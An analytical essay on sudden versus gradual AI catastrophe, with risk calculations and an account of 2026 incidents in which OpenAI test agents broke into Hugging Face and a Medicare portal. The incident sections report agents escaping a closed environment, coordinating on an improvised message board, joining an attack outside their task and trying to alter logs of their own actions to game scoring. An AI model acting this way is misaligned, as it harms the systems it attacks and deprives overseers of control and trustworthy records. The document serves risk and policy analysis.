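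An argument about how likely one route is may not apply to the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists reasons experts have given for doubting a sudden takeover, such as physical limits on how fast AI can improve itself and the chance to add safety controls at each stage of development. The physical limits give little reason to doubt the slow route, which doesn't require a sudden leap in ability.

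Disagreement between people is also much larger than any difference between routes that these surveys could reveal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and sceptical forecasters at 0.12 per cent.

### Time, warning signs, reversibility and intent

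The other four comparisons depend on the version of each route. An engineered pandemic and an AI takeover, for example, are both sudden but have little else in common.

| | Engineered pandemic | AI takeover | Many harms leading to collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first clear harm to catastrophe | Weeks or months | Unclear, possibly days | Years or decades | Years or decades |
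| Warning signs | Few until people fall ill | Misbehaviour in tests, unless the system hides it | Many, but hard to trace to AI | Few, since services may improve |
| Can people undo it? | Survivors can rebuild | Probably not if the system resists | Probably, unless something prevents rebuilding | Less easily the longer it lasts |
| Must someone intend harm? | Usually | No person, though the system seeks power | No | No |

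Even if a catastrophe would unfold within days, it may not begin for decades. Taken at face value, the institute's forecast for rapid progress places half of this century's risk after 2050, and institutions could decline a long way, or recover, before then. The safety leaders expect less time, with 2033 as their median date for a 50 per cent chance of AI that could do more than 90 per cent of today's jobs.

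Some people could survive an AI takeover. In a comment quoted beneath the safety leaders' survey, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25 per cent. Otherwise, some people would survive without power, much as they would after gradual disempowerment, so a fast takeover could be as hard to reverse as a slow one.

Intent affects which defences work. A government can threaten a would-be bioterrorist with prison, but it cannot deter a catastrophe that results from millions of people each choosing a convenient product. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can pose an existential risk even if no human or machine wants to harm humanity. The law can still make careless companies pay for damage they should have foreseen.

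### How weak institutions raise the sudden risk

The slow route can contribute to a sudden catastrophe, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a sudden danger, such as an attempted AI takeover, has a 10 per cent chance of arising. If strong institutions stop 90 per cent of such dangers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent. If weak institutions stop only 60 per cent, the chance is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 per cent. The risk quadruples even though the institutions have not collapsed and would still stop most dangers.

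Now suppose that institutional decline also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe directly. Which route is worse depends on who gets the blame for the extra 3 points:

| How to count the extra 3 points | Sudden route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the event that finally causes the catastrophe | 4% | 2% |
| Blame the decline that let the event succeed | 1% | 5% |

Both ways of counting are defensible, because those 3 points of risk require both a danger and weakened institutions. Removing the danger would eliminate all 4 points of sudden risk, and restoring the institutions would eliminate 3 of them. These reductions add up to 7 points, which is more than the total of 4, so they cannot be separate shares of it.

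Comparing how much each measure would reduce the risk is more useful for deciding what to do. If institutions are weak, halving the chance that the danger arises would cut the risk from the sudden route from 4 to 2 per cent. Raising the share of dangers that institutions stop from 60 to 80 per cent would have the same effect, so the better choice is whichever costs less.

Institutions also affect what happens afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of an existential catastrophe on this path as

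*p*<sub>cat</sub> × (1 − *Q*<sub>cat</sub>)

where *p*<sub>cat</sub> is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q*<sub>cat</sub> is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss if one happens. If strong institutions make *Q*<sub>cat</sub> 80 per cent, the result is 1% × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. If weak ones make it 60 per cent, the result is 4% × 0.4, or 1.6 per cent, which is eight times as high.

All of this assumes that institutions can stop the danger. Someone who thinks nothing could stop a superintelligence once it existed would set both success rates near zero, and strong institutions would do almost no better than weak ones. Institutions would then matter mainly by preventing anyone from building it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that personal estimates of doom depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions will respond. A high estimate for a sudden catastrophe may therefore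 already reflect a low opinion of governments.

### When the sudden event comes first

A sudden disaster can also destroy institutions directly, as when the 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed many civil servants and wrecked the presidential palace, the parliament and most ministries. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment. If a pandemic left hospitals and tax offices short of staff, they might hand the work to AI within weeks, with no time to test it and little reason to give it back to people later.

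Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. After the Reichstag fire in 1933, a decree suspended civil liberties in Germany and stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government later declared new emergencies, first over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine.

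Some societies do take such powers back. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies began to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked its existence to reporters. Ending the programme required a source, a free press and a legislature willing to act, all of which the slow route would weaken.

A serious AI attack could give a government reasons to watch everyone's computers, take over AI laboratories and reserve the best models for itself. Any of these measures might prevent a second attack, but together they would give whoever was in office much of what a lasting dictatorship needs.

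A smaller shock might instead make a society safer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 tested how well companies and governments respond to such warnings.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice its agents' misbehaviour before they attacked Hugging Face in July. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

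In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed. The repair accidentally erased a message board that the agents had improvised to share information, but they built another within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders in charge of the response had not realised that the erased board existed, even though colleagues had seen an agent using a message board in May.

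Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

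OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it was slow to detect it, mainly because what one team knew did not reach the people making decisions. Some of the agents also made detection harder by looking for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would read those records.

That finding comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some of those who joined recognised that the attack was outside their task.

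The investigation gave the public far more detail than a company's own report would have, but its independence had limits:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine. The earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.
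- The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".
- They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR therefore could not judge why OpenAI had missed the signs in May and June, which is the most important question for preventing a repeat. It has since called for independent investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One reader of the report, in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

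OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible, delayed some training and tightened its test environments. According to CyberScoop, it now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it. An automatic pause might have prevented the mistake of 27 June, when people saw an alert and let the test continue. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

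### Three months to reach the government

A less dramatic breach took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show where the time went:

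| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it (by 12 August) | up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare (10 September) | at least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for about a day and a half. The agency's staff had to confirm the weakness before they passed the news on. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay. OpenAI accounts for about 83 of the 92 days, but with a faster-moving danger, nine days inside a government could also be too long.

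The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If the law takes effect before something worse happens, the government will have learned from an event that did little damage.

### California goes to court

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other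 incidents*, 2026).

No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says that it has been open about what happened and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives some support to the second point, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. Sharing a problem with other companies does not excuse any one of them, but it is a reason for rules that cover them all.

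California wants OpenAI to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in other ways. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue and change how it works. A court order to change how OpenAI works would matter most, but a contested case can take years, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

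### Measures that help on both routes

The failures of 2026 were mostly failures to pass on information, check it independently or act on it. Dealing with slow harms requires the same three abilities, though in a different form.

| Measure | Against sudden danger | Against slow decline | Gap exposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies and possible victims | Reveals patterns in small harms | A warning sat in a public inbox |
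| Independent evaluators | Test for dangerous abilities and concealment | Follow users and institutions over time | The company set the scope |
| Public capacity to respond | Contains an attack or outbreak | Clears backlogs and corrects wrong decisions | Nine days to reach the prime minister's office |

Incident reporting needs the most adaptation. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. Extending the duty to internal models would cover such cases.

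Incident reporting would do little for slow harms, which often have no incident to report. Regulators would instead need regular figures, such as how many automated benefit decisions tribunals overturn each month. A sharp rise in that number could have exposed Robodebt much earlier.

Public capacity is the most broadly useful of the three because no one has to guess the danger correctly. A government with good technical staff can have them trace a cyberattack one month and audit a welfare algorithm the next. Public capacity also costs the most, and its funding is easy to cut in a year without incidents.

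### Where the routes call for different things

The clearest conflict is over central control. If only a few closely supervised laboratories can build the most capable models, terrorists will find it harder to get one. But the supervisors and the companies that keep their licences gain great power. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Whether or not the order was a good security measure, it showed that one government can decide who abroad may use a leading AI system.

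One of the safety leaders expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, but also thought they were a likely source of an authoritarian state. If so, giving these agencies more power would reduce the risk of bioterrorism while increasing the risk of authoritarianism.

Publishing exactly how the agents broke into Hugging Face could help the next attacker, but keeping it secret makes it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's account. One compromise is for OpenAI to show everything to investigators it can't overrule and publish only what is safe.

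The need for fast safeguards is a less obvious source of conflict. OpenAI wants safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which in practice means using AI to monitor AI. Hugging Face relied on AI to analyse the attack, and METR relied on it to read the records, because no team of people could have read so much text in the time available. But each such step reduces people's role in oversight, which is how gradual disempowerment would proceed. Spot checks by people, like the random sample of rejected comments in the overloaded office, would at least show whether the AI monitors were missing anything.

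Governments can design rules that reduce some of these conflicts. Emergency powers can expire unless a legislature renews them. Courts can review licensing decisions, and the body that inspects laboratories can be separate from the one that uses their models for defence. Each safeguard somewhat slows the response to a crisis, and each depends on a legislature or court still willing to refuse the government.
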